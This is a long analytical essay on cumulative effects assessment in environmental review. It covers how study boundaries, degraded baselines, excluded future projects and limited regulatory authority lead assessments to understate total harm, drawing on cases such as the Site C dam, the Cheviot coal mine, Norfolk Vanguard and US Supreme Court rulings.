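*Cumulative effects assessment* (Therivel and Ross, 2007) compared project-level assessments in Canada with strategic assessments in the United Kingdom, which examine policies and plans before anyone proposes a particular project. Therivel and Ross concluded that assessors at both levels handled scale poorly, often had an unclear method or none for deciding what to include, and gave too little attention to past and likely future activities outside the project or plan. This is an expert judgement based on the literature and especially on cases they knew, and it gives no rate of error. Duinker and Greig cite a more systematic review of 12 Canadian cumulative assessments in 2001, in which Baxter and others also judged the choice of what to include inadequate.

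In the UK, assessors reportedly struggled to set boundaries even in strategic assessment, which starts earlier and has a wider scope than project-level assessment. This suggests that project-level assessment is only part of the problem.

A 2002 study by Elsa João, an environmental researcher at the University of Strathclyde, found that changes in scale affected the results of environmental assessments. The study varied the size of the study area and the amount of detail separately, according to a summary in a position paper from the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). It doesn't show that developers choose the scale that makes their own projects look harmless, which would take a comparison of the areas they chose with the areas they could have chosen.

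João (2007), in *A research agenda for data and scale issues in Strategic Environmental Assessment*, explains that the two kinds of scale are connected because an assessor who covers a very large area can rarely study it in much detail. She cites Gray, who studied land in Burkina Faso and thought that aerial photographs of a region would most likely lead to a different conclusion about whether the land was degraded than soil samples from farms would. Both kinds of scale also apply to time. Other researchers advised against using hourly positions to look for seasonal migration in the Porcupine caribou of Yukon and Alaska, because the animals' daily movements would obscure the pattern.

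João says corrupt practitioners or politicians might choose a scale to get the result they want, but she calls such abuse rare. Money may influence the choice more often. Her 2002 study found evidence that the scale of the data in a project assessment could depend directly on the assessment's funding. A company with a small budget may buy a coarse map because it is cheaper, and then miss the access roads.

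### Could a regulator set the boundaries?

Kennett left study boundaries off his list of structural problems because an assessor could always widen them. That is mostly right, but an honest and competent assessor can still produce the result in the last row of the table above. A simple rule would remove this error without changing the rest of the process. For each valued component, the developer would have to use the same area to list projects and to calculate shares.

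Cost limits how far a developer can extend the study area. Kennett quotes a commentary by Gordon Robillard, who thought it impractical to make a housing developer analyse its effect on riverside habitat in light of losses across the entire Fraser River Valley. Robillard doubted that even a major wood products firm could analyse its part in the decline of Pacific salmon, though he accepted that a proper assessment needs boundaries this large. The cost rises quickly if the assessor also has to keep the map detailed. João cites a recommendation that the smallest unit on a map should be two to five times smaller than the features of interest. To see access roads ten metres wide, an assessor would need units of five metres or less. At five metres, a study area of 5,000 hectares contains two million units and one of 100,000 hectares contains 40 million. Satellites can supply much of this data,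 but they can't count caribou or measure what is in the water.

A larger study area also worsens dilution, because each project's loss becomes a smaller percentage of the whole. A regulator that demands a regional study to avoid missing projects will therefore make each project's loss look smaller, unless it also requires the developer to report the hectares lost and the combined loss from all projects.

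Governments have tried several ways of taking some of these choices from developers, the weakest of which is advice. *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues, 1999) told Canadian assessors to treat it as "guidance material only". British Columbia went further on thresholds. Horvath, a practitioner, reports that the province's 2013 guidance adopted the principle that an assessor should define the point beyond which an effect is significant, and that the government then put this into the information requirements for several projects. Horvath was still surprised by how many practitioners failed to explain how they had judged significance. The province's experience and the findings of Murray and colleagues suggest that a threshold achieves little if the assessor may later argue the result away, but neither source compared assessments from before and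 after the guidance.

New South Wales gives a clearer example of an assessment boundary that moved. Preston (2020), in *Contemporary Issues in Environmental Impact Assessment*, explains that a developer must ask the state's planning secretary for assessment requirements before preparing its environmental impact statement, and that the statement must comply with them. For the Anvil Hill coal mine, the requirements called for a detailed greenhouse gas assessment. The developer counted emissions from the mine and from the electricity it would buy, but only briefly explained why it left out emissions from burning the coal. In 2006, the state's Land and Environment Court held that the decision to accept this assessment was invalid. A 2007 state policy then required decision-makers to consider such "downstream" emissions.

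Preston, the court's chief judge, writes that these and other indirect emissions regularly make up the largest part of a fossil fuel project's total. An assessment that counts only emissions from the mine and its power supply can therefore leave out most of the harm. In Gloucester Resources, a later case about another proposed coal mine, the developer's statement did count the downstream emissions. Official rules can therefore change what developers report, but they don't guarantee a different decision. In 2018, the court considered a challenge concerning the Wilpinjong coal mine and found that the authority had taken the downstream emissions into account as the policy required. Developers can also still make one mine's emissions look tiny by comparing them with the world's total.

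Duinker and Greig would prefer to move most of the work from project assessments to regional assessments run by governments. Developers who later use the results would pay part of the cost, and smaller projects would be relieved of the task. They admit that this approach has a poor record. One framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine in southern Ontario had separate regional, subregional and project levels of analysis, but nobody used it to manage cumulative effects.

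Newfoundland's offshore waters got a regional assessment more than twenty years after the Terra Nova review. In April 2019, the federal and provincial governments agreed to assess exploratory oil and gas drilling across a study area of 735,000 square kilometres. The committee delivered its final report in February 2020 and acknowledged in its covering letter that the short time had limited its work. Nature Canada's *NL Offshore Drilling Regulation submission* (2020) called the assessment deeply flawed. Nature Canada is a campaign group and was arguing against relying on the result, but the committee itself had raised the problem of time. The large study area fixed the problem of assessing too small an area, but it also made any single project a tiny share of the total. Terra Nova's project area, about 67 square kilometres, would be less than a hundredth of one percent of it.

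## Measuring from an already degraded baseline

The percentage of habitat loss reported in an assessment depends on the date of the habitat map as well as the area it covers. A developer who maps caribou habitat this year counts only what earlier roads, wells and logging left intact. The land those projects ruined is not on the map, so its loss becomes part of the baseline.

Public agencies do this openly. The Bureau of Land Management's *Cumulative Impacts*, part of the environmental study for revising three plans for American federal land, states that the impacts of past and present actions "are captured in the baseline conditions". The size of today's herd does reflect past actions, but a reader can't tell from a count of 600 caribou that there used to be 1,000. An assessor who measures change from 600 reports only later changes.

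### Ten projects at 7% each

Suppose a region has 10,000 hectares of habitat, and developers propose ten projects there, one after another. Each project clears 7% of the habitat that remains when its developer applies. The significance threshold is 10%, and each developer measures from the state of the region on the day of the application.

| Project | Habitat before it (ha) | Habitat it clears (ha) | Share of remaining habitat | Share of original habitat | Original habitat left afterwards |
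|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 7.0% | 93% |
| 2 | 9,300 | 651 | 7% | 6.5% | 86% |
| 5 | 7,481 | 524 | 7% | 5.2% | 70% |
| 10 | 5,204 | 364 | 7% | 3.6% | 48% |

Suppose each project removes 7% of the habitat that remains when it is assessed. After n projects, 0.93ⁿ of the original habitat remains. After ten, that is about 48%, yet all ten developers have reported a loss of 7% and concluded that it is not significant. After twenty, only 23% would remain, and the next developer could still report a loss of 7% and reach the same conclusion.

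An official can't find the total loss by adding up these percentages. Ten losses of 7% add up to 70%, but the real loss is 52%, because each developer took 7% of a different amount. The earlier result about adding up losses applies only when they are measured in a common unit. In hectares, the ten losses sum to the total of 5,160.

Measuring from the original 10,000 hectares makes the tenth project look less harmful, because the 364 hectares it removes are 7% of the habitat that remained but only 3.6% of the original. The earlier baseline does, however, reveal the total loss of 52%.

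A regulator could therefore weaken the test by moving the baseline back without changing anything else. If the tenth developer wanted to clear 700 hectares instead of 364, the loss would be 13% of the remaining habitat, which exceeds the 10% threshold, but 7% of the original habitat, which doesn't. An early baseline makes the test stricter only if the regulator applies the threshold to the combined loss. The region would then exceed the threshold with the second project, which brings the total loss to 14%. The remaining habitat is usually the better denominator for the tenth project's own effect, because the surviving caribou have to live on it.

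### Forgetting the past and leaving it out

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a related problem in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation measures change against the world it first knew, commonly ignoring the baselines of earlier generations. Pauly has called this a form of collective amnesia. As a result, a fish stock can shrink for a century while nobody alive has seen more than a modest decline.

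The tenth developer could have all nine earlier reports and still calculate 7%, because its method starts from the present. Better historical records could correct the amnesia, but they would change the assessment only if someone required the developer to use them. The two problems probably reinforce each other, though, because an official who has only known the region at half its original habitat is less likely to ask for the original figure.

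*Including Past and Present Impacts in Cumulative Impact Assessment* (1996), an article by L. N. McCold and J. W. Saulsbury, addressed this omission with the recommendation in its title. There was a legal reason to follow it, since the American definition of a cumulative impact named past actions. Those actions add nothing to the total if the assessor includes them in the baseline and measures change from there. Past losses also affect how significant a new loss is. Clearing 364 hectares may be minor in a region that still has 95% of its habitat but serious in one that has half.

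*Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, published by the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 1997, advised analysts to describe how human activities had altered existing conditions and, where possible, to identify trends. It also stated that its recommendations were not legally binding. Even an agency that followed them could describe the region's history well in one chapter and then measure every effect from present conditions in the next.

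### The Site C dam

BC Hydro, British Columbia's public power utility, did something close to this when it proposed the Site C dam on the Peace River. The dam would flood 83 kilometres of the river, downstream of the existing Bennett and Peace Canyon dams. In August 2013, the federal and provincial governments appointed three people to review the project.

BC Hydro used existing conditions, with both dams in place, as its baseline. According to the Joint Review Panel (2014), this was one of the options in the 1999 federal practitioners' guide. The guide's reasoning was that the further back assessors look, the less descriptive information they have and the more they must rely on qualitative judgement. The official guidelines for BC Hydro's impact statement called for a narrative about the existing dams. The company supplied one, acknowledging that the dams completely block fish from moving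 upstream and injure or kill some that pass downstream, but it drew no conclusions about cumulative effects.

In its formal cumulative analysis for fish, BC Hydro considered two other developments, the Dunvegan hydroelectric facility and the Montney gas field. It found that neither affected the local study area, so neither would act cumulatively with Site C. It reached this conclusion without taking into account the two dams that had already transformed the river.

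The Joint Review Panel counted the existing dams' effects on fish. BC Hydro itself had reported that the river below the Bennett Dam had a disproportionate mix of fish sizes because of how the dams regulate the flow. Site C would extend these effects along another stretch of the river. It would also probably eliminate three species from the area and might reduce genetic diversity among fish that migrate long distances. The panel concluded that the project would cause significant adverse cumulative effects on fish.

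BC Hydro predicted that Site C itself would have significant adverse effects on fish, and the panel agreed. But the baseline excluded the harm from earlier dams, so the assessment understated the total.

BC Hydro's vegetation figures illustrate the arithmetic of the ten projects. The company rated an effect as high if it changed a component by more than 20% relative to the baseline. It calculated that the project could affect 766 of the 1,699 hectares (45%) of riparian forest in the local study area that might contain an at-risk plant community. If, hypothetically, an earlier baseline had included twice as much of this forest, the same 766 hectares would have been 23% of it, so a present-day baseline can make a project's own share look larger.

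Participants in the hearing wanted a baseline from about 1950, before the Bennett Dam. The Joint Review Panel accepted that BC Hydro had followed federal and provincial guidance, and called its review of existing and future projects laudable, but agreed with participants that the company should have included the two dams explicitly. It also rejected BC Hydro's claim that too little information was available. The available sources included air photos, earlier impact studies, historic maps and anthropological research. People who had lived through the construction of the dams, or had learned of the effects from their elders, also testified. Pauly feared that each generation would lose this kind of knowledge. The panel wrote that missing data about past projects had become "a common excuse" for avoiding cumulative assessment.

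The panel went further and wrote that an assessment based on existing conditions does not accurately reflect a project's incremental effects. This is too strong as a general claim, because in the ten-project example, measuring from existing conditions gives the tenth project's increment exactly. The claim is more plausible for the Peace River, where the panel found that some effects of the older dams were continuing and would act together with those of Site C. A single year's survey can't show whether a fish population is stable or still falling because of a dam built decades earlier.

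The Joint Review Panel found significant cumulative effects on fish, vegetation, wildlife, heritage and the traditional use of land by Indigenous peoples. Some of these effects were already significant without Site C. BC Hydro had reported such effects for three valued components, so its baseline had not entirely hidden the state of the region. The panel took these existing effects as a sign that the region had already crossed a threshold.

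No one knows how far BC Hydro understated the total. The company had collected limited quantitative information about the wider region, so the panel had to judge cumulative effects qualitatively. BC Hydro responded to the panel's report that it expected its mitigation measures to largely offset the project's effects, although the panel had concluded that no mitigation could fully make up for the lost fish habitat.

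### When nobody measured the earlier state

At Site C, information about the past existed, and the dispute was over whether BC Hydro should have used it. In other cases, nobody recorded the earlier state. Kennett's second structural problem, inadequate baseline data, is mostly about these cases.

His example is diamond mining in the Northwest Territories. Prospectors rushed to stake mineral claims, and the first major mine went through its environmental assessment, before the regional baseline study could produce useful information. Several years later, when a second major mine was under assessment, critics still argued that there was too little information about cumulative effects. By then, a survey could no longer show the region as it had been before the first mine.

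Kennett explains why this keeps happening. A review panel usually lacks the time and money for a long baseline study once an assessment is under way, and it generally can't start one before anybody has applied. The panel could recommend rejecting the project because the effects are too uncertain, but that wouldn't produce the missing baseline data. The first developer in a remote area has at least some of the money, but much of the benefit of a regional study would go to competitors, who could then get permits more cheaply. It also seems unfair to make a company with a small project pay for a study of a very large area. Where earlier developers monitored the effects of their projects, the results may not be available to anyone else.

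Gaps in baseline information can last for decades. Kennett also cites a 1994 commentary that noted deficiencies in the baseline information for natural gas development in northeastern British Columbia. Twenty years later, the Joint Review Panel for Site C, which is in the same part of the province, was still recommending that ministers consider commissioning a regional baseline study.

Missing data and a degraded baseline lead to different errors. If nobody knows how many caribou there were in 1950, a guess may be too high or too low, whereas starting from today's herd always leaves out past losses. But the first problem often leads to the second, because an assessor who has no figure for 1950 can easily use this year's count instead. The 1999 practitioners' guide noted that in practice the past scenario often defaults to the year in which the assessor collects the baseline data.

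### The case for starting from today

Duinker and Greig are severe critics of Canadian practice, but they think assessment should look forward. They write that the effects of past projects cannot be undone "in the sense of turning the clock back". In their view, the past is useful only for learning how an ecosystem responds to pressure, and the futures with and without the project must both start from actual present conditions.

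The right way to calculate a project's marginal contribution is to compare the future with the project to the future without it, rather than to today. Suppose the herd of 600 caribou would fall to 500 over twenty years without the mine, because of the old roads, and to 470 with it. The mine's marginal contribution is a loss of 30. An assessor who compares 470 with today's 600 would attribute a loss of 130 to the mine. One who assumes that the herd is otherwise stable would subtract 30 from 600 and predict 570 caribou, 100 too many. To avoid this mistake, the assessor needs to know about past projects, which may still be reducing the herd.

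Duinker and Greig also want to keep the total stress on each valued component within tolerable limits. An official who knows that a herd needs 500 animals to sustain itself can tell that 470 is too few without knowing whether the herd once had 1,000 or 5,000. Duinker and Greig concede that the threshold is often unknown. The herd's earlier size may then be the best yardstick available, even though it doesn't show how many animals are enough. Their first suggestion for mitigation is to reduce the effects of past and present developments where possible, for instance by cutting pollution from existing plants. That requires finding out which of those developments are still doing harm.

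Developers also have reason to keep past damage in the baseline because they may otherwise have to pay for it. *The Environmental Baseline vs. The Proposed Action*, by the law firm Stoel Rives, argues that under American endangered-species law, an existing dam's ongoing effects belong in the baseline. Federal wildlife agencies issue an opinion on whether a proposed action would jeopardise a protected species. If they count the dam's ongoing effects as part of that action, they can require the licensee to take more measures, including measures that address the existing dam.

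The fairness argument is strongest when somebody else caused the damage. A mining company has good reason to object if a regulator makes it restore habitat that loggers destroyed. In the Site C case, though, BC Hydro itself owned the two older dams. A company that builds in stages can treat the damage from its earlier projects as part of the baseline for its next application.

Regulators can also count past damage without holding the newest developer responsible for it. The endangered-species rules did something similar, according to *Establishing a Point of Reference*, a set of slides from 2013. The agencies added the effects of a proposed action to the environmental baseline, which included past and present impacts in the area, but they used the species' status to judge whether the action jeopardized it. In the ten-project example, the last developer would be responsible for 364 hectares,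 while the official deciding on the project would also see that only 48% of the habitat was left.

Nossaman's *California Court Complicates Environmental Baseline Determinations* explains that California law generally requires agencies to measure a project's effects against the conditions that exist when they approve it. But the state's courts have refused to let a developer dismiss what its project adds to an existing problem on the grounds that the problem is already large.

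### Which year to start from

An assessor who wants an early baseline has to pick a date, and the choice can greatly change the result. Say the caribou herd had 700 animals in 1930, after an outbreak of disease, and 1,000 in 1950. Today's herd of 600 is 14% below the first figure and 40% below the second. Neither date is obviously correct, since starting from a low point tends to understate the harm and starting from a peak tends to exaggerate it. Participants at Site C proposed 1950, which had a clear rationale because it preceded the first of the large dams, but many regions have no such dividing line.

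Fire, disease or weather may have caused some of the decline between an early count and today's, so the difference between the two counts is not the same as aggregate harm. To measure that harm, the assessor has to estimate what the herd would have done if nobody had built anything. Even with a perfect estimate, people who know that half the habitat has gone may still disagree about whether the region should accept losing the next 364 hectares.

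Current guidance largely lets the assessor choose the baseline date. In 2014, the Joint Review Panel asked the federal assessment agency to urgently update its guidance and explain when and how to use each option for setting the past boundary. Describing earlier conditions is still optional under the 2023 federal framework, so a developer could probably make the same choice as BC Hydro. In the United States, the Council's repeal removed the general definition that mentioned past actions, though an agency may still choose to reconstruct an earlier state.

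The panel thought no single developer should have to evaluate all the projects in a region. British Columbia was already running a pilot project on cumulative effects around Dawson Creek, also in the northeast. The panel wanted the province to extend the pilot to produce a regional baseline and thresholds that every developer there would use.

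## Other developers' plans and the lack of power over them

With a shared regional baseline, every developer in northeastern British Columbia would know what earlier projects had done to the land. But a cumulative assessment is also supposed to cover what other companies intend to build next, which the baseline wouldn't include.

Canada's 1999 practitioners' guide divided future projects into certain, reasonably foreseeable and "hypothetical" ones. A project is hypothetical if there is considerable doubt that anyone will ever build it, for instance because a company has only discussed it. Assessors usually leave hypothetical projects out, so the predicted total excludes their effects.

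Some rules exclude more of other developers' plans. Canadian governments must consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that could harm their rights. Audino, Axmann and colleagues explain in *Forging a Clearer Path Forward for Assessing Cumulative Impacts* that this duty doesn't currently cover the expected impacts of other planned developments. In the United Kingdom, regulations from 2017 refer to "existing and/or approved" projects. Two planning consultants, Georgina Dowling and Ceara Shields, welcome the shorter list of projects to assess in *Demystifying Cumulative Effects* (2020), a collection of articles from IEMA, the British professional body for environmental managers. They argue that including projects about which little is known distorts the assessment and makes it easier to challenge in court. They would still include a project that is very likely to reach the planning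 committee before or alongside the developer's own, if there is enough information about it.

Local officials don't always accept the shorter list. Dowling and Shields worked on two neighbouring, mostly residential developments off London's Old Kent Road, with applications at about the same time. Two officers from the same local authority handled them, and one required the assessment to include 11 more projects than the other did. The predicted future of the same surroundings therefore depended on how cautious the officer was.

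### Ten unlikely projects

The legal phrase "reasonably foreseeable" sets no probability threshold. American courts have asked whether an effect is likely enough that a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account. Suppose an assessor simplifies this test by counting a future project only if it is more likely than not to go ahead.

Ten companies each have an early plan for a project in the caribou range. Each plan has a 30% chance of going ahead, independently of the others, and each project would reduce the herd by 20 animals. All ten fail the test for inclusion, so the assessor predicts no further loss. But the expected number of new projects is 10 × 0.3 = 3, with an expected loss of 60 caribou. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

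Each exclusion is reasonable by itself. The error is to infer from "each of these is unlikely" that none of them will happen.

The obvious correction is to multiply each project's harm by its probability and add up the results, which gives the right average of 60. This works even if the projects are not independent, but the average can hide the danger. Say the herd has 600 animals, the developer's own mine will remove 20, and the herd needs 500 to sustain itself. It could then survive four more projects but not five. How likely five are depends on whether the ten companies decide separately or are all waiting for the same rise in the price of coal:

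| | Ten independent decisions | All ten depend on the coal price |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of new projects | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one | 97% | 30% |
| Chance that the herd falls below 500 | 15% | 30% |

An assessor who reports only the average would predict a herd of 520 in both cases, which looks safe.

The more-likely-than-not test can also make the total too high. If each of the ten plans had a 70% chance of going ahead, the assessor would count all ten when only seven should be expected. But in a region that is just opening up, most plans are at an early stage, so the test will usually make the total too low.

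### Confidential plans and the first developer

An assessor can only weigh plans that they know about. Kennett notes that a comprehensive assessment may need detailed information about the operations and plans of competitors and other businesses, and that this information is often confidential. A mining company that reveals where it will dig next may find that a rival has staked the neighbouring claim, or that the landowner has raised the price. (AI developers know similarly little about the models their rivals have yet to release.)

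*Cumulative Effects*, a set of conference slides (Brescia, Grant and Williams, 2026), includes an account of Australian practice by Jenny Pope, a former member of Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority. Developers there worry that they can't get data from other companies and that they will have to share their own, which they regard as commercially confidential. A developer who wants approval also benefits from listing few other projects.

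Even if nobody kept secrets, the first developer in a region would have the least to report. Suppose ten projects arrive over twenty years, each removes 20 caribou, and each developer can count only its own project and the ones before it. The first developer reports a combined loss of 20, the fifth reports 100 and the tenth reports 200. Each report is accurate given what was known at the time, but officials have already approved nine of the ten projects by the time they read the figure of 200.

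The first project can also make later ones more likely. A mine in a remote valley needs a road and a power line, and once these exist, other companies can work there more cheaply. If the road and power line raise the chance of each of ten other projects from 10% to 30%, the expected number of later projects rises from one to three. The two extra projects would reduce the herd by 40 animals, twice as many as the mine would. The mine's marginal contribution doesn't include these 40, because the developer calculates it with everything else held fixed. The first developer could therefore calculate its marginal contribution correctly and still leave out most of the harm that follows from approving the mine.

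### The Cheviot coal mine

Cardinal River Coals planned a coal mine at Cheviot in Alberta, next to Jasper National Park. The mine would have 30 or more open pits, along with roads, rail lines and a power line, and would leave millions of tonnes of waste rock in stream valleys and elsewhere on the site. A joint federal and provincial review panel recommended approval in June 1997, and the federal fisheries minister authorised construction in August 1998.

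Forestry and other mining were also likely near the proposed mine, and both could affect the same wildlife and streams. But the panel reviewed the mine without all the available information about these activities. Kennett cites the panel's 1997 report to show that assessors may be unable to get existing data on other projects, and that other businesses may keep their plans confidential. Forestry companies usually plan their cutting years ahead, so at least some of the missing information probably already existed.

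In *Alberta Wilderness Assn. v. Cardinal River Coals Ltd* (1999), a case brought by five environmental groups, Justice Campbell of the Federal Court ruled that the panel had breached its duty to obtain all available information about likely mining and forestry nearby. It had also failed to consider that information in relation to cumulative effects and to draw conclusions from it. The duty fell on the panel rather than the company. Canadian law gave review panels the power to compel evidence, including confidential evidence, and the judge held that a panel must use that power when it knows relevant information exists.

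The judge also found that the panel had identified alternative ways of mining the coal but had not compared open pits with an underground mine, and that it had apparently never received a submission from one of the groups. He quashed the minister's authorisation.

The ruling weakens confidentiality as an excuse, because a panel can make a forestry company open its files even though a coal company can't. But most projects never go before a panel. A panel can also only demand information that exists, so its powers don't help with projects that nobody has planned yet.

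No higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. According to the Alberta Wilderness Association's *Federal Court Dismisses Company's Appeal of Cheviot Ruling* (2000), a press release by groups involved in the case, the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the company's appeal because it had missed the deadlines for its arguments and evidence. The hearings reopened, and the EUB-CEAA Joint Review Panel (2000) issued a second report later that year. The lawsuit forced the authorities to look again at the neighbouring activities, but the company eventually opened a mine at Cheviot.

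### Two wind farms at Necton

Confidentiality is a poor explanation when both projects belong to the same developer. The energy company Vattenfall planned two wind farms off Norfolk in eastern England, Norfolk Vanguard and Norfolk Boreas. Each needed a large substation near the village of Necton to connect to the electricity grid. The company applied for Vanguard first, in June 2018.

Randle and Sedgley explain in *No go for offshore wind farm DCO* that Vattenfall's environmental statement for Vanguard identified significant cumulative impacts from Vanguard and Boreas, including on the landscape at Necton, and that the information supplied for both projects was essentially the same. But the officials who examined Vanguard did not consider the combined impact, saying that details were limited and that a future examination of Boreas would be the best place to assess it. The energy secretary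 also left the question for the Boreas decision and approved Vanguard.

Raymond Pearce, a local resident, challenged the approval of the Norfolk Vanguard wind farm. In the High Court case *Pearce -v- SoS and Norfolk Vanguard* (2021), Mr Justice Holgate ruled that the minister had acted unlawfully by putting off an assessment that he had the information to make. The judge quashed the consent, according to *High Court Quashes Norfolk Vanguard Windfarm Decision* (2021), a summary by the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building.

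In this case the developer reported the total and the public authorities set it aside. Waiting until Boreas was judged to consider both substations together would have limited what officials could decide. Vanguard would already have had its consent, and its substation would have been part of the background against which they judged Boreas. They could still have refused the second substation, but it would have been too late to decide whether Necton should have either.

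After the ruling, the government delayed its decision on Boreas until December 2021 to allow for more information, including on the cumulative impacts of the onshore substation (Planning Inspectorate, *Boreas Decision Letter*). It then approved Vanguard again in February 2022 (government press release, *Norfolk Vanguard development consent decision announced*, 2022). The second approval doesn't mean that the new assessment was pointless, because a minister could consider both substations and still decide that Vanguard's planned capacity of about 1,800 megawatts was worth the damage to the view.

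### Scenarios instead of a list

The Boreas examination considered two scenarios, one of which assumed that Vanguard would be built first. Greig, Pawley and Duinker proposed a more general version of this method in a 2004 report for Canada's federal assessment agency, to aid cumulative assessment. The assessor describes several plausible futures for the region and predicts the condition of the valued component in each, so they no longer have to decide whether each uncertain project counts.

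The assessor might describe three possible futures for the 580 caribou that would remain after the mine, with one, three or eight further projects. If each project removes 20 animals, the herd ends up at 560, 520 or 420. A regulator can see that the herd stays above 500 in the first two futures but not in the last. It might then approve the mine and announce that it will allow no more than four further projects.

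Ten uncertain projects can be built or not built in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so an assessor has to choose a few scenarios to study. A developer who wants a reassuring result can choose three mild ones. Ten developers in the same region may also choose ten different sets, so that nobody can compare their results. A government could solve both problems by writing one set for the region and requiring every developer to use it.

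It is also unclear what a regulator should do with a bad scenario. Without a probability, the figure of 420 caribou could be a serious warning or a remote possibility. If the regulator refuses the mine because of that figure, the company loses its project because of eight others that may never be built. This is a fair objection to refusing the mine for that reason alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the scenario out of the assessment.

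Anastasia Fleming, another contributor to the IEMA collection, advises assessors who lack information about other developments to state the limitations clearly rather than speculate. This is more honest than not mentioning the gap, but if the results table still contains a zero for those projects, a reader who looks only at the total will take the zero as a prediction.

### When the culprit is not under review

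Even a complete list of projects doesn't give anyone power over them. The mine developer can't close a neighbour's logging road, and often the body that reviews the mine can't either. Audino and colleagues, a group of lawyers that includes one at the pipeline company Enbridge, write that project reviews generally lack the tools to deal with an issue bigger than any one project. They add that developers often struggle with cumulative impacts because nobody has clearly divided the work between developers and governments.

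William Ross, a Canadian specialist who called cumulative assessment "both impossible and essential" in the title of a 1994 paper, asked what should happen when the main cause of harm is a project that is already licensed and not under review. Suppose hunters use a licensed logging road to reach the caribou and kill 20 more animals each year than the herd can replace. The proposed mine would remove 20 animals once. If the panel refuses the mine, it delays the herd's decline by about a year. Closing the road would save the herd, but the logging company has a valid licence and isn't part of the review.

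The panel could approve the mine because refusing it wouldn't save the herd, or refuse it because the herd can't withstand any further loss. Neither decision deals with the main cause. A government may be able to reopen the logging licence, but this usually takes a separate procedure and perhaps compensation.

Offsets can let a developer act on damage outside its own project. A mining company might pay to replant abandoned roads, to give the herd some habitat in exchange for what the mine destroys. The slides by Brescia and colleagues mention strategic offset funds in Australia, and offsetting, restoration and disturbance fees in British Columbia. These measures work best on old damage that no one benefits from continuing. If the logging company still uses its road, the mining company can pay to close it only if the logging company agrees.

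Lack of power over other developers' plans can lead to errors in estimating total harm. Developers and reviewers have little reason to pay for a careful study of harm that none of them can reduce, so they may study it badly or not at all. They also tend to judge the project by its own contribution, since this is the only part of the harm that the decision can change.

In the same slides, Sheila Williams of the Tsawwassen First Nation, near Vancouver, objects to this division of responsibility. She wants developers to "stop blaming Crown's mismanagement" and take responsibility for what they add to existing cumulative effects. She is equally critical of the government, which she believes sees its role as continuing to say yes to projects. Her territory has no thresholds, and she writes that everything there already feels over one.

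The government that issues all the licences has power over the total harm, even if no single review does. In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), the province's Supreme Court held that British Columbia had breached its treaty obligations to the Blueberry River First Nations by allowing industrial development to accumulate across their territory. The claim concerned the province's conduct over many years of permits, so the province couldn't defend itself by arguing that each permit was small. Jennifer Grant of the BC Energy Regulator cites the ruling as part of the background to the province's current efforts, which include regional and watershed planning.

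### The race to be approved first

When a regulator sets a limit on the total, developers have to compete for the remaining capacity. Jo Cottin and Kate Wigley, two more contributors to the IEMA collection, give the example of a minor road that can carry 200 vehicles an hour and already carries 100. Three proposed shops would each add 50, bringing the traffic to 250, which is more than the road can carry. Cottin and Wigley say a shop is "disadvantaged" if its assessment presents this combined figure, because the shop contributes only 50.

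Now suppose the local authority decides the three applications one at a time. The first shop brings the traffic to 150 and the second to 200, so both are within the limit. The authority then has to refuse the third, although it would add as much traffic as each of the others. Every developer therefore has a reason to apply early, even if that means rushing its studies, and to keep its traffic forecast low enough to stay within the limit.

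Pope reports that Australian developers fear having a proposal refused because it is the one that takes the total over the threshold. They also complain that there are no clear thresholds. These concerns are in tension, since a clear threshold would make it easier to identify the project that exceeds it.

The race is unfair to whoever applies last, but it doesn't have to harm the herd or overload the road. If the authority measures the total properly and enforces the limit, the total stays within the limit whatever order the applications arrive in. The authority can also avoid the race by collecting the applications and deciding them together. It could then choose the two most useful shops, or ask all three to generate less traffic.

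### Lack of authority in American law

Lack of power over a harm can also become a reason not to assess it. The United States Supreme Court accepted this reason in *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). The country had long barred most Mexican trucks from travelling beyond the border zone. The president intended to lift the restrictions, but Congress withheld funding to process the truckers' applications until a federal safety agency had issued new rules. The agency assessed the environmental effects of its rules, including the effects of additional roadside inspections, but left out the exhaust from the Mexican trucks that would then enter the country.

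The Court unanimously upheld this assessment. The agency had no power to keep out trucks that met its safety rules, so in the Court's view it was not a legally relevant cause of their exhaust. Information about the exhaust couldn't have changed the agency's decision. The challengers argued that the assessment should also inform the public. The justices answered that public comment is meant to help the agency decide, and this agency couldn't have acted on comments about keeping the trucks out.

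The challengers also relied on the regulation about cumulative impacts. The justices held that the agency had to consider what its own rules would add once the president had lifted the restrictions, and that it had done so. Because the baseline already included the trucks, their exhaust did not appear as a change. This resembles the baseline problem at Site C, except that the harm in the baseline was still in the future.

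*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) went further. A group of Utah counties wanted to build a railway of about 88 miles connecting the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, approved the line after producing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court found that the Board had not adequately analysed the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at the other end.

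The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, reasoned that the act requires agencies to study the "proposed action", which was the railway. The drilling and refining would be separate projects, in other places and later in time, and the Board had no authority over them. He added that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choice of where to end its analysis, because demands for ever more study had delayed projects and raised their cost. He accepted that an agency may have to study a project's own distant or delayed effects, such as pollution that runs down a river. Three other justices agreed with the result on a narrower ground, closer to the 2004 case. They reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of harm from the oil it would carry.

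There is a good case for these rulings. A railway regulator knows little about refineries, and analyzing them at length would take time without giving it any power over them. Other authorities regulate wells and refineries, and they can examine the harm when somebody applies to build one. If every authority assesses its own part properly, their assessments together could cover the total harm.

That last argument depends on every part having an assessment and on someone adding up the parts. But drilling on private land often needs no federal decision and therefore no federal assessment. Even when someone does add up the parts, separate reports can miss a combined effect, as with the two projects on the stream. A legislature deciding whether to restrict drilling might also want to know how much drilling the railway would cause, although the Board could not act on the answer.

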